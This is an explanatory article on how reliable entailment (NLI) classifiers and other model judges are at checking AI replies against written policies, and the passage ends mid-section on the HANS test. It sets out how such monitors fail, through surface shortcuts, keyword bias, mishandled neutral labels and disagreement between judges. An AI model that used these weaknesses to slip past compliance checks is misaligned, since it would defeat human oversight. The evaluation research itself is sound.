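# How Reliable Entailment Models Are as Judges of Whether AI Behavior Complies with Policy

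## What does it mean to judge compliance with an entailment model?

An entailment model is a classifier that takes two texts and outputs whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers in natural language processing have worked on this task, called natural language inference (NLI) or recognizing textual entailment, since the early 2000s. They wanted a general test of how well software handles meaning. Developers now also use these models to check whether an AI system obeyed a written rule.

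The rules come from policies, the documents that set out how a company wants its AI system to behave. A busy system produces far more replies than people can read, so developers often have a second model check them. A model in this role is a policy judge. It takes a rule and a record of behavior and returns a verdict on compliance. An entailment model seems well suited to this because the rule and the reply are both ordinary text, and whether the reply broke the rule seems to be a question of whether one statement follows from another. It is also small and cheap to run. It is unclear, though, whether its verdicts depend on what the rule and the behavior mean or only on surface cues that correlate with the right answer.

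### Textual entailment and its three labels

NLI researchers call the text taken as given the premise and the statement tested against it the hypothesis. In logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world where the premise is true. NLI uses a looser notion. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) contrasts the two and calls the looser one "entailment by democracy", meaning that entailment depends on how people ordinarily judge the pair.

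The looser notion goes back to the first shared competition on the task, run by the European research network PASCAL and documented in *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). In that competition, one text entails another if people would typically infer the second from the first, using common background knowledge. Very probable inferences count as true. For example, one news sentence in the data mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. In theory he could have been wounded in the shootout and died the following year, but the annotators marked the pair as true. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* kept the same standard, under which a text entails a hypothesis if a human reader would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true".

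The first competition had only two answers, true and false. The three labels used now, entailment, neutral and contradiction, are easiest to see in the Stanford corpus SNLI. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built it from photo captions, as described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Crowd workers saw a caption and wrote one new caption for each label. In the example from their instructions, the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors." It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick," which might be true but doesn't follow from the caption. It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch," since the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. Entailment need not hold in reverse, since animals outdoors need not be dogs in a field.

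When Bowman and colleagues had five people label each pair in a sample, they agreed least on the neutral label. Agreement corrected for chance (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.60 for neutral, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) attributes the difficulty with neutral to the category itself, which includes both pairs on unrelated topics and pairs where the hypothesis is more specific than the premise. In a compliance check, a reply about gardening and a reply that hints at a drug dose without giving one can therefore both be labeled neutral towards "the reply states a drug dose".

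Datasets also differ in what they count as entailment. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), which deals with Hebrew, instructed annotators to label a plausible but unstated detail as neutral, and specified that "sounds likely" is not enough. Under that guideline, the cardinal's date of death looks much less likely to count as entailed. An entailment model learns whichever convention its training labels follow, and the person who later enters a rule will rarely know which one.

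Much of the training material is also short and literal. SNLI premises average 14 tokens (words or pieces of words) and hypotheses about 8. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) distinguishes entailments that follow from the wording from implied ones, which also require, for example, world knowledge or a sense of what a speaker means. It puts the implied share in SNLI at 9.33 percent.

### From two texts to a verdict

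Most entailment models used as classifiers are cross-encoders, which process both texts together in one pass. A bi-encoder instead turns each text into a list of numbers separately and then compares the lists. SentenceTransformers' *Cross-Encoders*, the documentation of a widely used software library, describes cross-encoders as more accurate but notes that they must run again for every pair of texts.

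The standard design comes from *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). The software cuts both texts into tokens and joins them into one sequence, with a special symbol at the front and a separator between the texts. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes which text the token belongs to. The network's layers then update every vector using all the others, so "20 mg" in the premise can change how the network represents "dose" in the hypothesis, and vice versa. After the last layer, the vector at the front symbol serves as a summary of the pair.

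A final layer turns that summary vector, $h$, into three scores, one each for entailment, neutral and contradiction. A softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In the form given by *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision models, with the three labels written in:

$$z = Wh + b, \qquad p_E = \frac{e^{z_E}}{e^{z_E} + e^{z_N} + e^{z_C}}$$

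Here $W$ and $b$ are numbers fixed in training, and $z_E$, $z_N$ and $z_C$ are the three scores. If the hypothesis describes a violation, the judge then flags the reply when $p_E$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, say 0.5. Whoever deploys the judge picks $\tau$, which is not learned in training. A lower value catches more violations but also causes more false alarms.

A common variant throws the neutral score away. The code on the model card of Facebook's *bart-large-mnli*, a popular entailment model, keeps only the other two:

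$$p'_E = \frac{e^{z_E}}{e^{z_E} + e^{z_C}}$$

Leaving out the neutral score can reverse a verdict. Suppose a reply has little to do with the hypothesis, and the scores are 0.5 for entailment, 4.0 for neutral and −0.5 for contradiction (invented numbers). The full formula gives an entailment probability of 0.03. The variant gives 0.73 because it compares entailment only with contradiction, which is even less likely. At a threshold of 0.5, one judge passes the reply and the other flags it, even though both use the same network.

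### Two ways of casting a compliance check

A medical chatbot might have the rule *do not state a dose of a prescription drug unless the user says a clinician prescribed it*. A user asks, "What's the normal amount of this blood pressure drug?" and the chatbot replies, "Most adults take 20 mg once a day."

In framing (a), the behavior is the premise and the hypothesis is a plain statement about it, such as "the reply states a drug dose". Because the rule has an exception, the check needs a second premise-hypothesis pair, with the user's message as the premise. The scores below are invented.

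| Premise | Hypothesis | Scores (entailment, neutral, contradiction) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's reply | The reply states a drug dose | 4.1, 1.2, −2.0 | 0.946, 0.052, 0.002 |
| The user's message | The user says a clinician prescribed the drug | −1.5, 2.8, 0.9 | 0.012, 0.860, 0.129 |

The model scores "the reply states a dose" above the 0.5 threshold and "the user mentioned a prescription" below it. A line of ordinary code combines these two results into a verdict of violation.

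The entailment model received two statements that somebody derived from the rule, not the rule itself. If that person had forgotten the exception, the model could not have detected the omission. The reply also depends on the user's question for its meaning. It never uses the word "drug", and 20 mg could be of anything, so a human reader fills in the rest from the question. The annotators for the first PASCAL challenge had the same problem with pronouns and replaced them with the names they referred to. A developer can do something similar by including the user's question in the premise with the reply.

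In framing (b), the premise is the policy, here the dose rule word for word, and the hypothesis describes the case, with something like "the chatbot may tell a user who has mentioned no prescription that most adults take 20 mg once a day". Contradiction now means a violation, entailment means that the policy allows the reply, and neutral means that the policy does not settle the matter. Nobody has to paraphrase the rule, so its exception stays in place. Instead, the description of the case has to include every fact that could affect how the rule applies. Using the reply alone as the hypothesis would not work, because a rule about what a chatbot may say neither supports nor contradicts a claim about what most adults take.

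The closest thing to framing (b) in a mainstream toolkit is NVIDIA's *Compliance integrity evaluation*, which uses a general language model as the judge. The judge receives the policy text, a prompt and a reply, and returns a status for each section of the policy. One failed section makes the whole reply non-compliant, and the tool reports the percentage of compliant replies. The judge can also mark a section as not applicable, and in the sample output a reply with that status counts as compliant. Anyone who uses framing (b) must also decide whether to treat neutral as compliant when the policy doesn't address the behavior.

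### Where entailment models sit among policy judges

Guard models, which developers train specifically to screen prompts or replies, are an alternative to entailment models for judging compliance. Some guard models apply a fixed list of harm categories, and others apply a policy supplied at the time of use. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, notes that there is no common standard for evaluating them.

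Many guard models are generative language models that write out their verdict as text. *GLiGuard* (2026) points out that their latency grows with the length of the output and that they use billions of parameters for what is essentially a classification problem. The paper's model, also called GLiGuard, is a compact encoder that scores a text on several safety tasks in a single pass, with up to 16 times the throughput of generative guards and up to 17 times lower latency.

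Reasoning judges are among those that use the most compute, because they write out steps before giving a verdict. The guard model in *AdaGuard* (2026), for instance, takes policies at run time and works through each one separately, writing what the policy requires, then how the input measures up, then an answer. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) measured the overhead of a different reasoning judge, which writes a case for "safe" and a case for "unsafe" before it decides. On the same 500 prompts and the same type of processor, it took 0.664 seconds per example, compared with 0.067 for a judge without the reasoning.

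A tenfold difference in speed matters when the judge has to run on every message before the user sees a reply. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system that aims to keep nine in ten guardrail calls under 100 milliseconds. Its guard is a language model rather than a small encoder, but it outputs only a single token, allow or block, and all requests share the same opening instructions and policy text. The median delay was 19 to 25 milliseconds, excluding network and application overhead. So the need for speed counts against long written reasoning more than it favors entailment models.

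Entailment models are small enough to run on modest hardware, and they take new rules in plain words. *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (2019) proposed entailment as a way to apply labels for which a model has seen no examples. A policy team can use the same method to enforce a new rule the day they write it, with no training data.

### How to score a judge

Suppose 1,000 replies contain 50 real violations, and a judge flags 80 replies, of which 40 are real violations (invented numbers again). Precision is the share of flagged replies that are real violations, here 40 out of 80, or 0.50. Recall is the share of real violations that the judge flags, here 40 out of 50, or 0.80. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

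$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.50 \times 0.80}{0.50 + 0.80} \approx 0.62$$

The same judge looks much better on accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, because 950 of its 1,000 verdicts are correct. But a judge that never flagged anything would also get 950 right. Many studies therefore prefer macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. The judge above has an F1 of 0.97 on the compliant class, so its macro F1 is 0.79, while the judge that flags nothing scores 0.49. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026), a benchmark of classifiers on unfamiliar labels, uses macro F1 as its main metric because it gives every class equal weight, however rare.

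Unlike these figures, AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen violation a more suspect score than a randomly chosen compliant reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Aarab uses it to compare models whose scores are not probabilities. But a judge with a high AUROC can still fail at a particular threshold. For example, one that gives every violation 0.03 and every compliant reply 0.01 has an AUROC of 1.0 but flags nothing at a threshold of 0.5.

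### CrossingGuard, an entailment-based guardrail

CrossingGuard is a family of small cross-encoders for this kind of work, released in November 2025 by Lee Miller, who publishes as dleemiller on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The models use a version of framing (a) in which the premise is a user's prompt and the hypothesis is the guardrail (dleemiller, 2025, *CrossingGuard-NLI*). In the opening example, the prompt asks about a chief executive caught on camera at a concert, and the guardrail reads "The prompt requests information about a corporate executive incident at a public event". The model assigns entailment a probability of 99.9 percent. It scores a sales message about data pipelines, tested against the same guardrail, as a contradiction at 99.7 percent, which makes sense because the hypothesis is a claim about the prompt, and the claim is false.

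The prompts come from public safety datasets such as WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0. Language models wrote three hypotheses for each prompt, one per label, and a scoring program penalized hypotheses that an existing entailment model classified too easily. The language models had particular trouble writing neutral hypotheses, so the program kept generating until it had at least one probable neutral case. Other models then assigned the final labels. An entailment model and a language model each labeled every training pair, and a second language model decided the label when they disagreed, which happened in about a quarter of cases. In the test set, all three models labeled every pair.

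dleemiller's *CrossingGuard Medium* reports that the medium-sized model has a macro F1 of 0.913 across the three labels on that test set. The large model, which has 0.4 billion parameters according to dleemiller's *CrossingGuard Large*, has an accuracy of 0.920 and processes about 361 pairs a second on a single workstation GPU. That is fast, but a cross-encoder needs a separate pass for every rule, so it would check only about seven messages a second against a policy of 50 one-statement rules.

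An F1 of 0.91 is a good result, but it is little evidence of how the model handles rules that other people write. The same generator produced the test and training hypotheses, and dleemiller advises users to write theirs in the same style, starting with "The prompt" or "The user", then a verb of intent, then the thing to catch. Company policies are not written that way. Models also assigned the labels, so the score measures agreement with those models rather than with a person who knows what a rule is for. And the premises are all prompts, whereas applying the dose rule means judging a reply.

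The other rows of the same results table suggest how much the match between training and test data contributes to accuracy. Six general-purpose entailment models had accuracies between 0.70 and 0.88 on the CrossingGuard test. The least accurate of them beat CrossingGuard's medium model on a general entailment test, 0.796 to 0.778. The most accurate, ModernCE-large-nli, was also used to tune the program that generated the hypotheses, which may have made the test match that model's judgments more closely.

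A demonstration by dleemiller shows that an entailment model can misjudge even a simple statement. The user says "Can you put on some Andrew Hill for me?", a request for a jazz pianist's music. The model correctly gives 99.8 percent to "The user wants to play music or audio content", but it also gives 71.0 percent to "The user wants to send a message or communicate with someone", which is wrong. The developer attributes the error to "put on" followed by a name being a common sequence in communication. A different demonstration in the same article treats any score above 70 percent as high confidence.

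## Is following a rule the same relation as entailment?

A lease says "Tenants must give notice", and a tenant leaves without giving notice. The tenant has broken the rule, but the two statements don't contradict each other, because both are true whenever a tenant breaks this rule. An entailment model that applied the standard labels strictly would label the pair neutral, as it would the lease rule paired with "The tenant owns a bicycle".

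Entailment relates statements by their truth. A premise contradicts a hypothesis if the two cannot both be true. A rule, however, specifies what ought to happen, which may differ from what does happen. *Deontic Logic* (2006), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's overview of the logic of obligation and permission, contrasts obligation with necessity. Whatever is necessarily true is true, but something can be obligatory without being true, because people violate obligations. In the standard formal model, a rule defines a set of acceptable worlds. "Tenants must give notice" means that tenants give notice in all of those worlds, and the actual world may not be among them.

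Some philosophers go further and deny that rules are true or false. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the logician David Makinson to this effect. On this view, a rule can't strictly be a premise or a hypothesis. Yet people often draw conclusions from rules, and these conclusions seem as inescapable as any others. This puzzle is known as Jørgensen's dilemma. The dilemma matters less for entailment models than the tenant example does, because NLI labels follow how people ordinarily judge a pair, and even someone who thinks rules can be true has to accept that a breach doesn't make them false.

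What does follow from the rule and the fact together is a third statement, that the tenant violated an obligation. The logician Alan Ross Anderson built a definition of obligation on this idea. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

$$O\,p \;=\; \Box(\neg p \rightarrow s)$$

Here $O\,p$ means that $p$ is obligatory, $\Box$ means "necessarily", $\neg$ means "not", and $s$ stands for "some demand has been violated". The lease rule becomes "necessarily, if the tenant gives no notice, some demand has been violated". From this and the fact that the tenant gave no notice, $s$ follows by ordinary logic. So entailment can express a breach, provided that the premise contains both the rule and the behavior and the hypothesis is that the behavior violated the rule. But the step from "must" to "a violation if not" is built into the formula, and a model trained on photo captions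 has had little chance to learn it.

### Two repairs

A defender of entailment models can reply that developers can still use them despite this. A model learns how to assign its three labels from its training pairs, so if annotators label each breach as a contradiction of the rule, the model will learn to do so too. Alternatively, the developer can keep the model as it is and rewrite the rule as a factual statement about the behavior. For example, "Tenants must give notice" becomes "The tenant gave notice". A report that the tenant left without notice contradicts the second sentence but not the first.

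Both repairs work in principle. Training on compliance labels is expensive because people who understand the rules have to judge many pairs. It also produces a different classifier, whose score on a general entailment test is no longer much evidence of how well it works. The new classifier can handle a new rule without new labels only if its skill carries over to rules that were not in the training data.

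Rewriting a rule as a statement needs no training data, but whoever rewrites the rule has to interpret it, instead of the model. The model then checks only whether the statement is true of a reply. Ordinary code has to handle the rest of the rule, or it goes unchecked.

### What a factual rewrite leaves out

The chatbot's dose rule, with its exception for users who say that a clinician prescribed the drug, kept its meaning when rewritten as two statements and a line of code. The exception needs particular care. Gupta and colleagues represent exceptions as defaults in answer set programming, a logic programming language. A program can conclude that a bird flies unless it can show that the bird is an exception, such as a penguin. The language has two kinds of "not", one that holds when the program fails to prove a statement and another that holds only when it can prove the statement false.

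An entailment model's labels allow the same distinction. Contradiction means that the text shows the statement to be false, while a low entailment score means only that the text doesn't show it to be true. In the worked example, the statement about a prescription came out as neutral, and the code treated this as enough to rule out the exception. That was right, because the exception depends on what the user said, and the user's message was available. If the rule had instead said "unless a clinician has prescribed it", a neutral label wouldn't show whether the exception applied, because the user may have a prescription and not have mentioned it.

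Many rules depend on outside facts, such as the user's age or something the user said ten messages earlier. If the premise leaves these facts out, an entailment model cannot recover them, but it will still output a label.

A related problem arises when the text neither supports nor contradicts the statement. This is true of every row below, so the correct label is always neutral.

| Rule | Statement the model tests | What neutral means |
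|---|---|---|
| Do not state a dose | The reply states a dose | The reply complies |
| Tell the user to ask a pharmacist | The reply tells the user to ask a pharmacist | The reply breaks the rule |
| Do not discuss doses with users under 18 | The user is under 18 | The text does not settle whether the rule applies |

A judge that treats every neutral label as compliant will pass the reply that left out the pharmacist, but treating them all as violations will flag most harmless replies. The developer has to decide how to treat neutral labels for each rule, which requires the kind of reading the model was supposed to do.

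Before an entailment model can judge behavior that isn't text, a person or a program has to describe that behavior in words. An AI agent that deletes records, for example, leaves a log of commands. "The agent removed 40 duplicate records" and "The agent removed 40 customer records without asking" could describe the same command, but only the second includes what a judge needs to apply a rule about asking first.

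Entailment best fits the rule that an answer must be supported by the documents supplied with the question. The documents are the premise and the answer is the hypothesis, and both state facts. The answer complies exactly when the documents entail it. A neutral label also has a fixed meaning, since an answer that the documents neither support nor contradict breaks the rule. Outside facts don't matter because the rule excludes them. How accurately models perform this check, especially on long documents, is a separate question.

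### Obligation, permission and prohibition

A developer can also leave the rule as written and describe the case as a claim about what is allowed, as in framing (b) for the dose rule. The rule and the claim then both concern what ought to happen, so they can contradict each other. But the model has to get the relations between "must", "may" and "must not" right.

In deontic logic, any one of these notions can define the others. Starting from obligation, permission $P$ and prohibition $F$ are:

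$$P\,p = \neg O\,\neg p \qquad\qquad F\,p = O\,\neg p$$

Let $p$ be "the chatbot states a dose". The chatbot may state a dose unless it has an obligation not to. "Not required to state a dose" ($\neg O\,p$) allows the chatbot to leave the dose out, while "required not to state a dose" ($O\,\neg p$) forbids it from stating one. Standard deontic logic also assumes that obligations never conflict, so whatever is obligatory is permitted, but a chatbot can be permitted to state a dose without being required to.

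In *Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses*, Ichida and Meneguzzi (2020) trained a small, ordinary entailment model on SNLI, where it reached 82.1 percent accuracy, and then ran it on pairs of contract clauses. One clause in each pair came from a real contract, and a person had written the other to conflict with it. The model gave a score of 0.71 to the inference that a packer who "shall" deliver certain products "may" deliver them, but only 0.30 to the inference from "may" to "shall". This difference is in the right direction, because an obligation implies permission but not the reverse.

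The model did worse on other examples. For a clause about who pays property taxes, it gave a score of 0.88 to the invalid inference from "may" to "shall". It also gave 0.92 to the claim that arbitration in Tampa entails arbitration in St. Petersburg, Florida. Ichida and Meneguzzi concluded that the model relied on keywords such as modal verbs and "not", and tended to disregard the action itself. They partly blamed the training data, because SNLI's captions are all in the present tense. The study reports example scores but no accuracy over the clause pairs, so it doesn't show how often these errors occur.

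The dataset also labels "shall" against "may" as a conflict, although "shall" logically entails "may". A contract lawyer has good reason to flag the pair, because a contract containing both leaves it unclear whether the duty is binding. So even when both texts are rules, "conflict" can mean something other than contradiction.

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested general language models more systematically. Its benchmark has 640 problems with a single premise and a hypothesis, covering 11 patterns of inference about obligation and permission. Another 480 problems have two premises, one of them a general rule. The paper compares these with matching problems about certainty and possibility.

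Without examples in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 84.2 percent of the single-premise problems about obligation and permission right, compared with 93.8 percent of those about certainty. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, got 70.3 percent on the obligation problems. One worked example per pattern raised GPT-4o's score to 97.0 percent, though Ozeki and colleagues warn that the model may be matching sentence patterns more than reasoning. When asked to reason step by step without examples, GPT-4o scored only 85.3 percent. All five models date from 2024, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

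Most of the models did poorly at inferring permission from obligation, which looks like the easiest step. In one item the premise is "You must take care of your health" and the hypothesis is "You can choose to take care of your health". GPT-4o answered that the hypothesis does not follow, which the benchmark counts as an error. Many English speakers would give the same answer, because "can choose to" suggests the person is also free not to. Part of the measured weakness therefore comes from the wording of the items. Hypotheses about what a chatbot "can" do have the same ambiguity.

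Two other results bear more directly on policy. GPT-4o scored lower on two-premise problems that contained negation. One of these invalid problems says that if Mia is a first-year student, she must submit assignments, and that she is not a first-year student, then concludes that she is not required to submit them. Some other rule might still require it. A policy judge makes the same mistake if it finds that one rule doesn't apply and concludes that the behavior is allowed. GPT-4o also got 94.0 percent of the single-premise obligation problems right when they agreed with common sense but 72.3 percent when they went against it, for example by denying that parents must care for their children. Company policies contain many rules that an outsider wouldn't expect, and a judge most needs to follow the text when applying those.

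Models can also react to the word "must" itself. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, took everyday sentences that express no duty, such as "I play with the boy's cars", and inserted "must", "should", "ought to" or "have to". They then asked language models whether each sentence was deontic (expressing an obligation). Six of the models labeled between 0 and 4 percent of the original sentences deontic. With the added words, the figure rose to between 54 percent (Llama-3.1-8B) and 98 percent (GPT-4o).

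People react to these words too, but less strongly. In a comparison with 100 participants, adding "must" to everyday sentences raised the average human rating of obligation from 1.90 to 3.33, and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90. The paper gives the scale once as 0 to 5 and once as 1 to 5, so the levels are only roughly comparable.

The wording of the question explains some of the effect, since a linguist might well call any sentence with "must" deontic. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether the sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o and two other models answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the keyword, though other models still reacted to the keyword. Giving the models four labeled examples and asking for reasoning also cut the average rate of yes answers on everyday sentences with keywords from 88 to 28 percent. In 110 scenarios where an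 emergency prevented someone from meeting an obligation, the keywords made little consistent difference. A judge with this bias would be most likely to make mistakes when telling binding rules from advice, since policies often use "should" for both.

### Training on compliance labels

The other repair is to train the model on pairs that experts have labeled for compliance. *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2025) did this for the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The paper's system, EXCLAIM, takes a GDPR requirement as the premise. The hypothesis is a passage from a data processing agreement, a contract between an organization that holds personal data and a company that processes the data for it.

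The best version, a network already trained on legal text, had a precision of 0.91, a recall of 0.86, and an F2 score (a variant of F1 that gives more weight to recall) of 0.87. These are good results, but their meaning depends on how the researchers made the labels. A pair counts as entailment if the passage belongs to the same requirement class as the premise and complies with it. For the other label, the researchers paired passages with requirements the passages did not match. The model mostly had to tell a passage about the right requirement from one about a different requirement. A harder and more useful test would include passages that address the right requirement but fail to meet it, such as a promise to report a data breach within a year when the law requires it within days.

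One of the published examples also supports this. The processor is required to help the controller consult the supervisory authorities before risky processing. In the passage, the processor promises only to fulfill any applicable data protection law, at the controller's request and expense, with no mention of authorities or consultation. The passage is labeled "entailment." A lawyer might accept the general promise as covering the specific duty, but a strict reader would call the passage neutral.

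An earlier system by other researchers also had an F2 of 0.87, though it sorted passages into requirement classes without reading the text of any requirement. A high score on these labels is therefore weak evidence that a model has compared the passage with the rule. The labels probably measure topic match more than compliance. They also concern what a contract says, not whether the company that signed it follows it.

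Evidence often supports a compliance claim only through several steps, a separate difficulty that the "multi-hop" part of EXCLAIM addresses. Ikhwantri and Marijan used assurance cases, structured arguments that lead from a main claim through sub-claims down to evidence. They paired statements several levels apart and gave some models the statements in between. For models without the intermediate statements, F1 fell as the paired statements got further apart. Models given the full chain did better on requirements held out of training.

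This is a reason to spell out the intermediate steps between a rule and a piece of behavior. It is weaker evidence about compliance itself, because language models wrote the assurance cases from the GDPR requirements, and the "evidence" in those cases doesn't describe a real system. Ikhwantri and Marijan acknowledge that their checks on this generated material don't fully assess whether it is logically valid or legally sound.

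### Vague terms and the single correct verdict

Both repairs assume that somebody knows the right answer for each case. But people don't always agree even about simple captions, least of all on the neutral label. Ichida and Meneguzzi reproduce an SNLI example that pairs a race car starting up in front of a crowd with a man driving down a lonely road. Four annotators chose contradiction and one chose neutral, perhaps thinking that the sentences could describe different scenes.

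SNLI takes its labels from the majority vote of annotators, but a policy's owner decides what its terms mean. If a company defines "medical advice" to include general facts about drugs, a reply containing such facts is medical advice under that policy, even if nine out of ten readers would disagree.

Often the policy's owner hasn't defined the term, and careful judges then disagree. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Each model judged the same 5,000 replies by OpenAI models, reasoning before it gave a verdict. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent of the replies as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 percent and o3 35.5 percent.

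Any two of the judges agreed on between 68 and 77 percent of replies, about 72 percent on average. This sounds better than it is, because judges that flagged replies at random at these rates would already agree about 52 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.72 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.42$$

In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an AI model wrote one. The judge o3 found the response compliant because it contained no false statements, but Claude 4 Sonnet found a violation because leaving out well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. The spec calls for accuracy but doesn't make clear whether an omission can violate that requirement. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attribute most of them to different readings of the spec, not oversights. They had designed the scenarios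 to force difficult trade-offs, so disagreement on everyday conversations is probably lower.

Concrete rules are easier to judge. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used model judges in *SpecEval* to check 16 models against published behavior documents, one statement at a time. They found it straightforward to evaluate OpenAI's rule that refusals should typically be a single sentence with a brief apology. A rule about imminent harm was much harder to evaluate. Under it, the assistant should try to prevent harm, but also admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. The judges marked replies non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR.

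Ahmed and colleagues say that the judges followed the narrow language of the rule and missed its spirit. Another possible interpretation is that the judges read the rule correctly and the rule is badly written. The right verdict depends on whether the rule's wording or its purpose takes priority. Only the policy's owner can decide that, and an entailment model has only the wording to work from.

These judges were all language models. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares two model judges with people on a similar task, deciding whether a reply fits a documented cultural norm. Three annotators, given the same information as the judges, gave 105 labels to 65 replies. They called 59.0 percent of the replies aligned with the norm, while the judges called 48.6 and 49.5 percent aligned. The figures imply that each judge differed from the human label about one time in seven, usually because the judge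 was stricter. The sample is small and a cultural norm is not an AI policy, but a gap of about ten percentage points is large for reporting how often a system breaks its rules.

For a rule like the one-sentence refusal, nearly every reply has a single correct verdict. When the record lacks a fact that the rule depends on, the correct verdict is "cannot tell", which a judge limited to yes or no cannot give. When a term is vague, borderline cases have no correct verdict until the policy's owner chooses an interpretation. Test sets usually store one label per case anyway, so a higher score does not always mean a better judge. Suppose that informed readers split evenly on 200 of 1,000 cases (invented numbers). A judge that gets all 800 clear cases right and matches the stored label on half of the others is 90 percent accurate. To reach 95 percent, a second judge would have to match the annotators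 more often on the disputed cases. That is an improvement only if the annotators speak for the policy's owner.

Developers can keep every annotator's label and report accuracy separately for the cases on which all annotators agreed. Zhang and colleagues suggest using disagreement between judges to find the passages of a policy that need a clearer definition or another example.

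## Do entailment models track meaning or surface cues?

An entailment model can reach the correct verdict without comparing the two texts. If most hypotheses containing "not" in a dataset are contradictions, a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the word appears, and it will do well on any test built the same way. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. A policy judge that relied on shortcuts would change its verdict with the phrasing of the rule or the reply.

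The standard training data are full of shortcuts, and models pick them up. How far current models depend on them is harder to establish.

### How the shortcuts got into the data

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the crowd workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses unintentionally created the shortcuts through habits that made the job quicker. In one premise, a woman selling bamboo sticks talks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis, that there are at least three people on the dock, drops most of the detail. The neutral one adds a motive, that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family. The contradiction adds a "not" by saying that she is not taking money for any of her sticks.

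These habits leave traces in the hypothesis. "Outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that workers were primed by an example in their instructions, in which dogs in a field became animals outdoors. Length also varies with the label. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, while 60 percent of entailed ones have 7 or fewer, possibly because workers often wrote them by deleting words from the premise.

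To measure how much these traces help a classifier, Gururangan and colleagues trained one on the hypotheses alone. It was a bag-of-words model, which counts words and pairs of neighboring words and ignores other sentence structure. You usually can't tell whether a hypothesis follows without seeing the premise, so the classifier should have done about as well as always giving the most common label. On SNLI, that label is right 34.3 percent of the time, but the classifier scored 67.0 percent. On MultiNLI (MNLI), a later dataset that crowd workers wrote in the same way from a wider range of texts, it scored about 53 percent, compared with 35 percent for the most common label.

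A partial-input baseline is a model that receives only part of the input. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested one that saw only the hypothesis. On six of ten datasets, it did better than always choosing the most common label. One of the six was SPR, whose pairs software had generated from existing annotations. There the model scored 86.6 percent, above the best published result at the time, 80.6 percent. It gained nothing on the other four datasets, so shortcuts of this kind are not inevitable. The gains relative to guessing were largest on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written to order. The baseline is still in use, for example in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), as a step towards training models that rely less on such cues.

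Having language models write the hypotheses, as CrossingGuard's developer did, doesn't obviously solve the problem, because language models have habits of phrasing too.

A hypothesis-only score shows how well a model could do on cues alone, but not how much a model given both texts uses them. Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full entailment models got 93.4 percent of SNLI's easy items right but only 72.7 percent of the hard ones. The gap suggests the model relied on the cues. But a model that used only the same cues as the classifier would have failed nearly all the hard items, so this one must have used the premise as well.

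### Word overlap and single-word changes

Other shortcuts involve both texts. The simplest is word overlap, which means answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 MNLI training examples where this gives the right answer and 261 where it gives the wrong one. Training on such data does little to push a model beyond the shortcut.

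They built a test set, HANS, on which the shortcut fails half the time. "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it. HANS also covers hypotheses that copy a continuous stretch of the premise or a complete clause from it. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains the clause "the artist slept" but does not entail it. They generated all 30,000 pairs from templates. The only possible answers are "entailment" and "not entailment", so guessing gets 50 percent.

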